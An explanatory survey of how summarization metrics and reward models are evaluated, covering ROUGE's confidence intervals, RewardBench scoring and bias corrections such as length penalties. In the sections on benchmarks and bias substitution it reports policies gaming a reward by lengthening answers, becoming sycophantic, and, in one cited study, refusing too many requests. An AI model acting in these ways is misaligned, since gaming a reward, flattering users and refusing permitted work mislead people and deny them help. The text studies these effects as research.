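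The correlations these studies compared were rough estimates. Deutsch, Dror and Roth measured their uncertainty with the bootstrap, a method that draws many new samples from the original data, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the correlation for each one. The range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results is a confidence interval.

On SummEval's ratings of 16 systems, the system-level τ of ROUGE-2 could lie anywhere from −0.09 to 0.84. This means ROUGE-2 could rank anywhere from about a tenth to more than half of system pairs differently from people, though the true value is probably nearer the middle. With the 58 systems of TAC 2008, the interval for τ was narrower, from 0.49 to 0.74.

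The width of a confidence interval for a metric's correlation with human ratings depends on what one resamples. Many people want to use a metric on new systems and new documents, so Deutsch and colleagues split each dataset in half, calculated a 95 percent interval on one half and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other. When they resampled only the documents, the interval contained it 58 to 70 percent of the time, depending on the dataset. When they also resampled systems, it did so 82 to 98 percent of the time. A correlation estimated from thousands of rated summaries from a few systems can therefore look much more certain than it is.

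Across these datasets, only BERTScore and a metric based on question answering were significantly better than ROUGE in several settings. Liu and colleagues also found wide confidence intervals with RoSE's annotations, and showed that rating more summaries narrows them.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) returned to the problem in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*. They surveyed recent papers and found that new systems beat earlier ones on CNN/Daily Mail by an average of 0.5 points of ROUGE-1. Meta-evaluations, however, also include pairs of systems that differ by five or ten points, and almost any metric ranks those correctly. Deutsch and colleagues recalculated τ using only pairs within 0.5 points of each other:

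| Human ratings | τ over all pairs | τ over pairs within 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval (16 systems) | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Bhandari and colleagues (25 systems) | 0.73 | 0.00 |

For a typical published improvement, ROUGE was about as good as chance at identifying the better system. BERTScore also got worse on close pairs of systems, though not as badly. On SummEval, its τ fell from 0.77 to 0.42 for the closest fifth of pairs.

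Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that few pairs are close. Sixteen systems make 120 pairs, and about a fifth of them fell within the limit, so a τ of 0.08 means a metric ordered roughly 13 pairs correctly and 11 incorrectly. The human rankings are also uncertain, since two rankings based on different random samples of the rated documents had a τ of at most about 0.85 with each other. The near-zero figures are still the best estimates available, and they fit the finding that metrics disagree within any narrow range.

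Researchers can improve these tests inexpensively in two ways. They can calculate a metric's averages on all 11,490 test articles instead of the 100 that people rated, which made the intervals 51 percent narrower on SummEval and 16 percent narrower on the other dataset. They can also spend their rating budget on direct comparisons between similar systems. Many of the small ROUGE gains reported over two decades were probably noise, but ROUGE can detect a large gain accumulated over years, and Deutsch and colleagues don't conclude that the overall rise was an illusion.

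### A metric that aged during one project

A metric can lose its value within months if the systems improve quickly. This happened to ROUGE in the work of Stiennon and colleagues. Its agreement with labelers fell from about 57 to 50 percent on summaries from the trained policy, while the reward models still agreed with them 62 percent of the time. The probability that the imitation model assigned to a summary, another possible measure of quality, also fell to 50 percent agreement or less.

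The later summaries weren't simply too alike for anyone to rank, or the reward models would have dropped to chance as well.

Stiennon and colleagues regularly collected comparisons that included summaries from the current policy, and retrained the reward models on all the data so far. This gave the reward models an advantage that ROUGE could not have. The 62 percent is therefore evidence for updating an evaluator as much as for learning one from human choices. Without updates, a reward model could become less reliable over time, as ROUGE did, and a test on last year's outputs wouldn't reveal it.

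### How reward-model benchmarks keep score

RewardBench (Lambert et al., 2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. A reward model gets credit if it scores the better answer higher, so random guessing earns 50 percent. The benchmark tests reward models on individual outputs, which is the right level for training.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. On most items, the reward model must score a correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing earns 25 percent. The 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u), mathematics, safety, staying on topic and questions with several right answers. About 70 percent came from real conversations with chatbots and had not appeared in other benchmarks. The final score is the unweighted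 average of the six category scores.

Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on the benchmark's second version than on its first. The change of format, from one wrong answer to three, could explain much of this drop. A model that beats any single wrong answer 90 percent of the time would beat all three only 73 percent of the time (0.9³) if its errors were independent.

Both formats mostly ignore the size of the scores, even though size matters in training. If a reward model ranks every answer correctly but gives them all nearly the same score, the policy gets almost no signal. Malik and colleagues cite 2025 work by Razin and colleagues on this effect. Gehrmann criticizes reward-model benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, for neglecting whether scores are well calibrated.

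The criticism is fair for five of the six categories, but the sixth, called Ties, does test how far apart the scores are. One of its prompts is to name a color of the rainbow. If a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 1.2 and "brown" 1.0, the order is acceptable because both correct answers beat the wrong one. But the gap between the two correct answers is 1.8, while the gap between "green" and "brown" is only 0.2. A policy trained on these scores would learn to say "red" much faster than it learned to avoid wrong answers. To get full marks, a reward model's gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than its gap between right answers. Only 102 prompts test this, but they count for a sixth of the final score.

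The leaderboard has the same problem with close pairs. Five models scored between 75.8 and 76.7, and the published table ranks them without margins of error. A rough calculation from the number of prompts in each category gives a margin of about plus or minus two points. Comparisons between the models are somewhat more precise than that because they all answer the same prompts, but a developer still has little reason to prefer the first of these five to the last.

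### From benchmark score to trained policy

Developers want to know how good a policy a reward model will produce, and a benchmark for reward models is itself a proxy for that. They could measure it directly by training a policy with every candidate, but this would take far too much compute.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a selection of reward models in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They trained policies with the models and had visitors to a public platform judge the results. They then compared 12 measures across 12 subject areas to find inexpensive tests that predicted those judgments. According to Gehrmann, a reward model's weak results predicted the quality of the policy better than its average result did. This makes sense if training pushes the policy toward the areas where the reward model is easiest to fool.

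Malik and colleagues checked their benchmark against best-of-N and reinforcement learning. For best-of-N, each of 113 reward models chose among 16 answers written by the same 8-billion-parameter model. Across the reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers on seven tasks. The reward models varied widely in quality, so easy comparisons may account for part of this figure, as they did for ROUGE.

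Malik and colleagues then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning with each of 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores predicted poor policies, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about equal quality. Some of the top scorers hardly helped. These had a different base model from the policy or were trained on different kinds of prompts. Other benchmarks also predicted best-of-N results well but reinforcement learning results poorly. They therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

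A benchmark predicts best-of-N results better than reinforcement learning results because in best-of-N, as in the benchmark, the evaluator picks from a few existing answers. During reinforcement learning, the policy's answers change in response to the scores and become less like the ones used to audit the evaluator.

Later work has found similar gaps. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes training a family of reasoning models, reports that larger reward models generally gave better results, but a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily give a better policy. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

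*R-Align* (2026) reports a sharper contrast between two language models used as judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar scores on three reward-model benchmarks. Each then provided the reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, code and general ability, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Judges with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ enough that one of them ruins a training run, though we can't tell from one pair how common this is.

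### Why some errors matter more than others

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer a partial explanation. Benchmarks count every wrong ranking equally, but training doesn't respond to them equally. In the simplest version of their model, the force with which training raises or lowers an answer's probability is

push = probability of the answer × (its score − average score)

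where the average is over everything the policy currently writes. An undeserved score does no harm if it is still below the average, because training lowers that answer's probability anyway. An error also has almost no effect if the policy hardly ever writes the answer. This protection weakens quickly as training continues, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that long training finds texts the proxy overrates.

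Some reward model errors even help training. Suppose the best answer deserves a score of 1 and has a probability of 0.001, a mediocre answer deserves 0.8 and has a probability of 0.2, and all others deserve −1. The average score is about −0.64. The push toward an answer is its probability times the gap between its score and the average, which is 0.2 × 1.44 = 0.288 for the mediocre answer and 0.001 × 1.64 = 0.0016 for the best one, so training at first favors the mediocre answer about 175 times as strongly. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy in this position can get stuck near the mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model gave the mediocre answer −1 instead, the policy would move straight toward the best one, though a benchmark would count that score as a mistake.

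They used these ideas to define a more lenient measure of accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse answers score below the policy's average. They then trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The new measure usually predicted how much the language models improved better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. The main experiments used another reward model in place of human judgment, so these figures don't directly measure what people would prefer. The trends were similar when a strong language model judged the results instead.

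If this account is right, no benchmark can give a reward model one score that holds for every policy, because the model's errors may be harmless for one policy and disastrous for another that writes different answers. Better benchmarks may still help. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports a significantly higher correlation with performance in both best-of-N and reinforcement learning than other benchmarks achieve.

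### Two fields that rarely cite each other

Reward-model researchers encountered many of these problems after summarization researchers had described them. Gehrmann measured how often the fields cite each other by collecting up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and sorting the works they cite by keywords. Fewer than 10 percent of citations crossed between fields. In papers on reward models, almost 40 percent of citations were to other work on reward models and reinforcement learning.

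The figure of under 10 percent is less striking than it seems, because keywords sort papers crudely and papers on metrics cited other work on metrics only 15 to 20 percent of the time. It also doesn't show that either field had missed anything useful.

Gehrmann therefore tested CometKiwi, a 2022 metric that scores translations without a reference. It has 550 million parameters, which is small by current standards. The test pairs came from a multilingual version of RewardBench, whose paper concluded that hard translation pairs called for more sophisticated methods but did not try any translation metric. For each pair, the evaluator had to pick the translation that people had rated higher. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on the hard pairs.

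| Evaluator | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

CometKiwi was the best of the three at judging translations into Chinese and nearly tied for the best on translations into German, but it was clearly worse on translations into English. The comparison should have included this specialized metric, which was already three years old, because leaving it out made the problem look less solved than it was. Similarly, in Gehrmann's test on SEAHORSE, a dedicated metric judged summaries better than prompted language models did. The CometKiwi result doesn't show that old metrics beat reward models in general, and GPT-4o is no longer a strong model.

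General reward models have a wider job than translation metrics, which score one quality of one kind of text. They must also score code, advice and jokes, and assess whether a policy should refuse a request. When to refuse depends on the rules of the company that runs the model, so two good reward models may be designed to score the same refusal differently. Gehrmann accepts this and doubts that general benchmarks can compare such models fairly. He proposes that the fields share methods for collecting ratings, handling ties and checking calibration, but keep separate evaluators and benchmarks, because if everyone trained and tested against the same few benchmarks, a flaw in one would spread to every model.

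### Tests that carried over and tests that were skipped

Reward-model researchers kept the basic test from summarization, which compares an evaluator's scores with trusted labels. They apply it to single outputs, which suits training better than the system averages that summarization researchers mostly reported. They also went further by checking whether an evaluator that does well on this test produces a good policy. Such checks took time to become routine. Gehrmann notes that OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, which extended training on human feedback from summaries to general instructions, contained no evaluation of its reward model.

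Developers of reward models have mostly not applied the statistical lessons of summarization evaluation. Leaderboards still rank reward models whose scores are too close to tell apart, and correlations across reward models of very unequal quality still overstate how well a benchmark distinguishes good ones. Developers also often rely on a public benchmark whose answers come from other models, although ROUGE's decline within a single project showed how soon such a test can become outdated. It would be more useful to have people compare a few hundred pairs of answers from the developer's own policy, with a fresh sample each time training has changed the policy noticeably.

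## Correcting one bias and strengthening another

If a reward model favors long answers, developers can subtract points for length. A benchmark may then show that the bias is gone, but training still moves the policy toward whatever else raises the score. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for cases where removing a reward's dependence on one surface feature shifts the policy toward other features correlated with it. In their main example, a length penalty made a model's answers shorter, but also more confident and less accurate.

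### Subtracting a feature from the score

A standard correction starts with a regression on a fixed set of answers, the audit distribution. Developers measure several features of each answer and find the weighted sum of features that best predicts the reward model's score r. If length has the weight g in that sum, then

corrected reward = r − g × length

Repeating the regression on the corrected scores gives a weight of exactly zero for length and leaves the other weights unchanged. The arithmetic guarantees this for any reward model, so getting this result on the data used to estimate g is no evidence that the correction works on other answers. Real reward models aren't linear, and a different set of answers would usually give a different g.

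An invented example shows how the policy can change in an unexpected way. Let the reward be

r = 2 × length + 1 × confidence

where confidence is how sure an answer sounds. Both features follow normal distributions in the starting model's answers, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a policy reaches the best possible trade-off between this reward and a KL penalty of strength β, the average of each feature moves by

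shift = (its own weight + correlation × the other feature's weight) / β

Hedging takes extra words, so suppose that length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5, and let β be 1.

| Reward | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Without the length term | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

The original reward's bonus for length encouraged hedging, which exactly canceled the effect of its bonus for confidence. Removing the length term removes this offset, so confidence rises by one standard deviation even though its weight in the reward is unchanged.

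The result depends on the sign of the correlation. Had the correlation been +0.5, confidence would have risen by 2 under the original reward and by only 1 under the corrected one, so correcting length would also have weakened the bias toward confidence. Lamparth and colleagues' definition of "substitution" counts any change in the second feature, including a decrease like this one, so the name is misleading for some cases.

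In practice, correcting one bias sometimes seems to weaken another. When Shinoda and colleagues applied a length penalty to the reward model FsfairX, its accuracy rose from 75.6 to 86.6 percent on pairs in which the better answer had fewer paragraphs, and from 71.1 to 77.3 percent on pairs in which the better answer had fewer exclamation marks. Long answers presumably tend to have more of both, so penalizing length also counteracts a preference for them. These tests used fixed pairs and no trained policy, but they are a reason not to assume that every correction strengthens another bias.

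### A length penalty during training

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. At the highest setting, shortening an answer from 204 to 170 tokens reduced the penalty by 2.7 points. They ran each setting four times with different random seeds.

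They then gave the policies 1,000 multiple-choice questions and 1,000 trivia questions. For each trivia question, a policy had to write its own answer and state the probability that the answer was correct.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
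| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Training without a penalty hardly changed accuracy or confidence, so the penalty, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the damage. Stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. The chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one fell from 72 to 65 percent, where 50 percent would mean that confidence carried no information.

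Most of the new overconfidence came from lost accuracy. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between average confidence and trivia accuracy grew by 19 points, as accuracy fell by 15 points and confidence rose by only 4. A shift toward confidence can't by itself explain the fall in accuracy, because sounding surer doesn't make a model's trivia answers less accurate. Likewise, in the linear version of the theory, removing the length term lowers quality only if length and quality are correlated, whatever happens to confidence. The experiment shows that the penalty had a harmful side effect, but the cause of the lost accuracy is unclear.

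The rise in confidence is easier to explain, because reward models tend to score hedged answers lower and a length penalty gives the policy a second incentive to drop the hedges. Lamparth and colleagues consider this explanation likely but did not test it directly. They suggest comparing answers of equal length to the same prompt to see whether the reward model scores the confident ones higher.

The strength of the penalty also matters. At λ = 4, answers were about as long as before training, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were borderline statistically significant. The researchers think four runs were too few to detect the effect clearly. Alternatively, a penalty may do little harm when it only offsets the lengthening that training would otherwise cause, and serious harm only when it makes answers shorter than before training. Results at λ = 8 also varied a lot between runs, with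 a 95 percent confidence interval for trivia accuracy of 29 to 52 percent.

All twelve runs used one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and lasted only 600 steps. A larger model might keep its accuracy under the same penalty or show a different side effect. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Miao and colleagues (2025), who applied a similar penalty to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Late in training, those policies became overly cautious and refused too many requests, which is nearly the opposite of overconfidence. Miao and colleagues gave only examples of this and did not compare these policies with ones trained without a penalty.

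Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, may be another side effect. In the Llama experiment, the researchers measured how often a policy gave up a correct answer when the user questioned it, and the penalty made no significant difference. They also analyzed 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the user's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, which suggests that rewarding brevity could encourage flattery. But they also cite a 2026 study by Beigi and colleagues in which training a policy to exploit either length or sycophancy increased both. Whether sycophantic answers are longer or shorter seems to depend on the type of answer.

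### Why a benchmark can't certify a correction

A benchmark for reward models records scores on a fixed set of answers. Even if it also recorded the scores before and after a correction, every relevant feature, and the true quality of each answer, it would not show which answers a particular policy will write.

That depends on the starting model as well as the reward. Under a KL penalty, the ideal trained policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

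(probability under the starting model) × e^(reward / β)

So the same correction can lower quality for a starting model whose long answers tend to be accurate and raise it for one whose long answers tend to be inaccurate.

Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four starting models. The reward is length + confidence + quality, and the correction removes length. The three features are uncorrelated in the benchmark's answers but may be correlated in the starting models' answers. The table again uses β = 1 and adapts the proof's numbers so that confidence rises, as it did in the experiment.

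| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The rows differ only in the starting model. The reward, the correction and the benchmark are the same in every row, so any score calculated from the benchmark is also the same. Adding more answers or measuring more features wouldn't change that.

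Benchmark scores can still be useful evidence, even though the proof rules out a guarantee. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Xueru Wen and colleagues (2025) with ten reward models. Benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-N and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. The proof also assumes that the benchmark's answers don't come from the starting model. If they do, developers can estimate what the trained policy will write by giving more weight to answers with higher rewards. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the starting model rarely writes, because the sample will contain few of them.

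A matching positive result is that developers can distinguish these outcomes by training one policy with the correction and one without it, then comparing the quality and features of their outputs. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by these differences. In practice, the hard part is measuring quality. Lamparth and colleagues, for example, would have found no harm from the penalty if they had used only multiple-choice questions.

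Choosing which features to track is also a problem. The researchers recommend at least length, confidence and sycophancy, but a policy may change in a way nobody thought to measure. They accept that a clean result can only mean "no substitution within the measured panel." Someone also has to decide which features are irrelevant to quality. Confidence is a doubtful choice, since a well-informed answer should sound more confident than a guess.

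They also say developers can use best-of-N or a short training run for the comparison and should repeat it with at least two unrelated starting models. Developers should report how widely the reward scores vary before and after the correction, because halving every score affects the policy as much as doubling β.

If subtracting the full length term lowers quality, developers can try subtracting only part of it. If quality improves with a partial correction, the full correction was too strong. If every partial correction also lowers quality, length probably contained useful information about quality.

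### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues applied this standard to 30 published works on correcting biases in reward models or in preference training. None reported enough to establish a clean success. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the fall appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods. Twelve reported better results from the corrected policies but did not measure enough side effects. The other 13 did not isolate how the correction affected the quality of a policy's outputs. No work in the survey measured the confidence of the resulting policies.

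The survey shows that researchers have rarely looked for side effects, though most of these works came out before anyone had proposed the standard. It doesn't show that substitution is common, and many of the corrections may have worked well.

The new tests also found that a correction can fail on the very feature it targets. For each prompt, a small model wrote 64 answers, and a reward model chose the best one. Lamparth and colleagues tried this with five reward models, before and after applying a regression correction for length by Huang and colleagues (2025). The average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to all prompts were pooled, but rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, among answers to the same prompt.

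A length correction fitted to answers pooled across prompts partly removes differences between prompts, which don't affect best-of-N selection. For one Skywork model, the correction changed the within-prompt correlation between reward and length from +0.07 to −0.14, so a mild bias toward long answers became a stronger bias toward short ones. The answers it then selected won 48.2 percent of length-controlled comparisons with the uncorrected model's selections. Another model improved slightly, with its selections winning 51.2 percent. Because the researchers measured only length, they couldn't tell whether the failures were due to overcorrection or substitution.

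### Biases that a simple correction can reach

Two months before the substitution paper, the same two lead authors published *One Bias After Another*, which tests a more precise correction. Fein and colleagues average a reward model's internal activations over long answers and over short ones, and take the difference as the direction that represents length. They remove the activations' component along that direction before the model computes its score. The same method works with any feature for which they can write contrasting examples.

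It reduced biases related to length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list of options. The length correction, derived from mathematics problems, also worked on a general benchmark, where it cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07 for the old DeBERTa reward model. In best-of-N tests on general prompts, a correction derived from similar prompts lowered the average within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 and improved the chosen answers for four of the five reward models. The fifth, from AllenAI, had little length bias on these prompts to begin with, and its corrected choices won only 46.2 percent of comparisons with its uncorrected ones.

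The right strength for a correction also varies by model. Fein and colleagues tried to reduce reward models' general preference for answers labeled "high confidence", and measured how well the confidence label a model preferred correlated with its ability to pick the correct answer. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, subtracting the whole component behind this preference raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but subtracting 1.5 times the component reduced it to almost zero. For Skywork-Llama-8B, subtracting the whole component lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, probably because that model's preference for confidence was partly justified.

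This method did not work well on two biases. The first was sycophancy, which the researchers tested on questions that each reward model could answer correctly without help. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five models favored it 24 to 63 percent of the time. Reducing this bias also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other problems. The second was a preference for the writing style of particular language models. Its correlations with reward averaged only about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairings of reward model and language model.

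Correcting several biases at once might guard against substitution, but Fein and colleagues did not train a policy with their combined correction, which is where substitution would appear. They did find that combining the corrections lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. Their statistical test was designed to rule out a loss of 5 points or more, so a smaller loss may be real.

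Shinoda and colleagues corrected five stylistic biases together by holding fewer than 2 percent of a reward model's neurons at typical values. Language models trained on the resulting preferences mostly improved. With the GRM reward model, for example, a Llama model's length-controlled win rate rose from 37.5 to 41.9 percent. But both reward models became slightly less accurate, by 1.1 and 0.7 points, on pairs in which the better answer had fewer paragraphs. The researchers suspect that the corrections interfere with each other. The changes are small enough to be noise, but it is still worth testing each bias again after correcting several.

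### Precedents in summarization

Summarization researchers often fixed one fault and then encountered another. NIST's word limit kept length from deciding comparisons between systems, but many systems then ended their summaries mid-sentence. In OpenAI's first summarization project, starting from a policy that already imitated human summaries reduced copying but also made the summaries less accurate.

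Calling these cases precedents for bias substitution is an inference. Lamparth and colleagues trace the idea to reward design and to image recognition, where Zhiheng Li and colleagues (2023) found that training a classifier to ignore one misleading cue made it rely more on another. In the summarization cases, NIST changed the task and OpenAI changed the starting model, but neither removed a feature from a learned reward. Copying had hidden the policy's weakness at paraphrasing, so reducing copying revealed an existing fault more than it created a new incentive.

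The closest direct evidence comes from a length penalty that Park and colleagues (2024) added to a method that trains on preferences without a separate reward model. Lamparth and colleagues report that, at one training setting, GPT-4 preferred the policy's TL;DR summaries to the dataset's preferred ones about 56 percent of the time without the penalty and about 45 percent with it. Park and colleagues did not consider the drop significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was. Each figure comes from a single training run, and GPT-4 may have preferred the summaries trained without the penalty just because they were longer. Even if the penalty made the summaries worse, nobody measured whether another bias had grown.

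The general lesson that fixing one fault is a reason to check again for others carried over. The specific claim that correcting a reward strengthens a correlated bias has been demonstrated fairly clearly once, in a small model, but not yet in summarization. A developer who adds a length penalty to a summarizer should therefore compare summaries from policies trained with and without it, checking at least whether they still include the important facts and preserve the source's uncertainty. Qualifications such as "may" and "according to police" take up space, so a policy can reduce its length penalty by dropping them.
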